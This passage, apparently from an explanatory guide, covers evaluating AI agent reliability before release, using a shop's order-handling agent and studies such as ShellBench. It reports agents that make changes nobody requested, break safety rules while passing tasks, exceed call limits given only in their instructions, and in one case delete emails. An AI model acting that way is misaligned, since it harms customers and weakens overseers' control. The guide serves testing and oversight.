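In 43% of failed runs, the databases contained a record or change that nobody had asked for, and in 25% an expected one was missing. Some runs had both problems. An agent that only leaves things out is usually easier to clean up after, so evaluators should count the two problems separately when deciding on release.

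### Four parts of reliability

Success rates don't measure everything a shop would want to know, such as whether the agent can tell when it has failed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, running each task five times.

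| Dimension | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Models that can solve a task often fail to do so every time |
| Robustness | Does it cope with tool failures, changed data formats and rewording? | Most models handled the injected tool failures well, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Confidence is closer to the overall success rate than it was, but still doesn't reliably separate good runs from bad ones |
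| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The predictability result limits how far a shop can rely on an agent's own judgement. If an agent is 90% confident about every task and succeeds on 90% of them, its confidence matches its success rate, but staff can't use it to decide which runs to check because it is the same for every run.

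The consistency score for outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It gives Agent A 64% and Agent B 100%. It would also give 100% to an agent that always fails, so it is useful only together with pass@1.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared agents' actions across repeated runs. The agents were much more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the project's online summary, reports the same result and concludes that agents need more stable planning.

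The order score can never be higher than the choice score, because two runs with different actions must also have different sequences. Only the size of the gap is informative. The order score also counts harmless variation as inconsistency, such as switching between two valid sequences in the shop example. The variation matters only if it ever puts the swap before the address change. An agent whose order varies can get this right in one test run and wrong in the next, so a single success is weak evidence that it will reliably meet any requirement about order.

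Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed. The overall reliability score is an average that includes things a customer would never notice, such as variation in running costs, so it may understate progress on the outcomes that matter to a shop. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster, and treat it as a separate hard limit.

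### ShellBench

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports results for newer models. ShellBench has 100 everyday office tasks, such as reconciling receipts or planning a group dinner. The request is usually short, but the agent typically has to search through almost 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. For 90 of the tasks, a judge checks the agent's work against a list of criteria, and the agent must meet every required one. The results cover 53,100 runs of twelve models in five harnesses.

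GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 62.5%. It solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, these figures would have been 95% and 24%, which means that it often failed the same tasks repeatedly. The judge assessed each run only once, so inconsistent judging may explain some of the variation.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 1.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra, too small a difference on 100 tasks to guide a shop's choice of model. The harness also mattered little. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports average pass rates that ranged from 42.9% with Claude Code to 45.2% with OpenClaw. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which helped develop the benchmark, but a lead of 2.3 points does little to promote OpenClaw. The small differences between harnesses don't contradict the gains from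 enforcement in code, because those gains came from rules written for particular tasks.

Many failures were omissions. In the dinner task, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but 331 runs failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of all failures involved missing information, and that the agent had already found that information in 87% of those cases.

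Other runs got the answer right but broke a safety rule. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) counts 2,589 safety failures, including simulated payment recommendations, among 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about 10%. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) gives a safety failure rate of 15.7% for all runs, which implies about 21% for incorrect ones. Correct runs broke safety rules less often, but still often enough to need a separate safety check.

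ShellBench fails a run for a missing file name just as it does for a safety violation. This makes sense for a strict benchmark, but a shop that used a single pass rate would treat an incomplete email and a payment to a fraudster as equally bad.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent makes a certain error in a share q of requests, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. With q = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. So if the error doesn't occur in 300 independent runs, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

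As a rule of thumb, n runs without an error show that the rate is below about 3/n:

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If errors occur, the shop needs more runs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. It needs 473 runs with one error, 628 with two or 773 with three. It should choose one of these plans in advance. If it adds runs after each error until the total looks good enough, it no longer has 95% confidence.

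A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes an error once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300. After a failed test, the developers may adjust the prompt and try again, but repeated testing can let a bad agent pass by luck. If the true error rate stays at 1%, each new set of 300 runs has a 5% chance of finishing without errors, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten sets will. Each retest should use new requests, and the shop should record how many attempts the agent needed.

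Model fees are a small obstacle compared with the work of writing and checking 3,000 different requests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* estimates the fees at about $3,200 for Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs, or 32 cents each, so 3,000 runs would cost around $950.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The shop could avoid that work by running its 14 requests 22 times each, or 308 runs in total. If no run failed, the result would seem to support the same 1% bound, but it would be much weaker evidence because the runs would cover only 14 different requests.

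Suppose the agent always fails a tenth of customers' requests and always passes the rest. If the shop had drawn its 14 requests at random from customers' requests, there would be a 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23% chance that none came from the failing tenth, in which case the agent would pass all 308 runs. With 300 different requests, the chance of missing the problem would be practically zero.

The uncertainty in a measured success rate has two sources. One is luck within each task, and the other is the choice of tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives the formula

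variance = (V + W/N) / M

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, V how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and W the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task reduce only W/N. Fourteen requests that always succeed show only that fewer than about 19% of request types always fail, even after a million runs.

The effect is large in Thinkingbox's results. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. About 610 independent runs would give the same precision, so running each of the 507 tasks 20 times added little precision over running each once. Kimi-K3's 10,140 runs gave the same precision as about 1,020 independent runs, because more of its failures came from chance variation between runs of the same task.

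Repeated runs are still the only way to measure pass^k and to learn whether a failure is occasional or permanent. The shop therefore needs two sets of tests:

- **Hard cases:** the 14 requests from the test plan, each run 20 times. The shop picked these because they are difficult, so their success rate does not predict how many real customers will have problems.
- **Ordinary requests:** at least 300 requests drawn at random from past conversations, with names and order numbers replaced, each run once. These can support a limit on the error rate, provided that future customers ask for similar things.

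### A release rule for the shop

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into regular use. A single threshold for all errors would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

One way to set separate limits is to start from costs. Suppose a harmless omission costs the shop $1 in staff time, a fixable error $5 and an irreversible one $50. The limits below keep the average cost of each class to 5 cents per request:

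| Error | Example | Limit | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless omission | The summary email leaves out the price of the jacket | 5% | At most 8 in 300 ordinary requests |
| Fixable error | The agent forgets to cancel the second order, which hasn't shipped yet | 1% | None in 300 |
| Irreversible error | The agent cancels the wrong order, and the item has sold out | 0.1% | None in 3,000, or approval by a person for every such step |

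The agent has to meet all three limits. Another shop would have different costs and limits. An omission can also be harmful. If the email leaves out that the refund is still pending, the customer may spend money they don't have yet.

For the hard cases, the shop can require no irreversible errors in any of the 280 runs. It should also investigate any request that fails more than once, since repeated failures suggest a lasting weakness.

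**A cap on actions** limits the damage an agent can do. The cost calculation assumes that one mistake affects one order, but an agent that has lost its instructions can repeat a mistake hundreds of times, as Summer Yue feared when her agent began deleting emails. The harness should enforce the cap, because the models in *CCTU* often exceeded call limits that were only stated in their instructions.

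The cap should apply to changes and leave look-ups mostly unrestricted, since an agent running out of permitted calls might skip the check it needs most. The shop request involves five changes if the refund is a separate call. A cap of eight changes per conversation leaves some room, with tighter limits of two cancellations and one refund per order. When the agent reaches the cap, the harness stops it and passes the conversation to a person.

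The customer already approves each change. For cancellations and large refunds, a staff member can also check the proposed tool call against the customer's message before approving it. If the agent proposes a wrong cancellation in 1% of requests and the reviewer catches nine out of ten, 0.1% of requests still end in a wrong cancellation, which just meets the limit.

Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct proposals may stop reading carefully. The shop can measure this by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. The harness must block these test proposals from running, even if the reviewer approves them.

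### A limited first release

The first real conversations are also a test. They have an advantage over repeated runs, because nearly every one is a new request from a different person. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 compound requests a day. It could release the agent in three stages:

| Stage | Who gets the agent | What people check | When the shop moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 requests a day | Staff approve every change | After 300 requests within the 5% and 1% limits, about six days |
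| 2 | 50 requests a day | Staff approve cancellations and refunds, and inspect the end state of every order afterwards | After 3,000 requests without a proposed irreversible error, 60 days |
| 3 | Everyone | Staff approve large refunds and inspect a random 50 requests a day | |

In the first two stages, the shop should count all the errors the agent proposes, including those that staff stop. If it counted only completed errors, it would be measuring the staff as well as the agent, and the result would no longer apply once staff stopped reviewing those steps.

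Staff also need to inspect the orders themselves, because a log of final errors would have missed most of the failures in Thinkingbox.

If an irreversible error gets through at any stage, the shop should pause that type of action, find the cause and go back a stage. For example, it can suspend cancellations while the agent continues to handle address changes.

The stages differ in how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Such an agent could stay in the first stage indefinitely and still save staff time, as long as reviewing its proposals is faster than doing the job by hand.

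### Testing again after a model change

A new model can invalidate all these results, even if it is better overall. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 attempts, compared with 128 for the older GPT-5.4. But it failed all 20 attempts at 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 solved at least 102 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved. A company that switched models because of the better pass^20 might find that some requests had stopped working entirely.

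The shop should run the old and new models on the same requests and compare the results request by request. Suppose that in 300 ordinary requests the new model fixes 12 failures and causes 4 new ones. Its success rate is then 2.7 percentage points higher than the old model's. If one of the four new failures is a wrong cancellation, the new model breaks the release rule despite its higher success rate.

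A new prompt, tool description, refund policy or compaction threshold can also change what the agent does. The shop can rerun the 14 hard cases after every change like this, and repeat the full test and the first release stage when it replaces the model. It should ask its supplier for a fixed model version, because otherwise the model may change without the shop knowing to test again.
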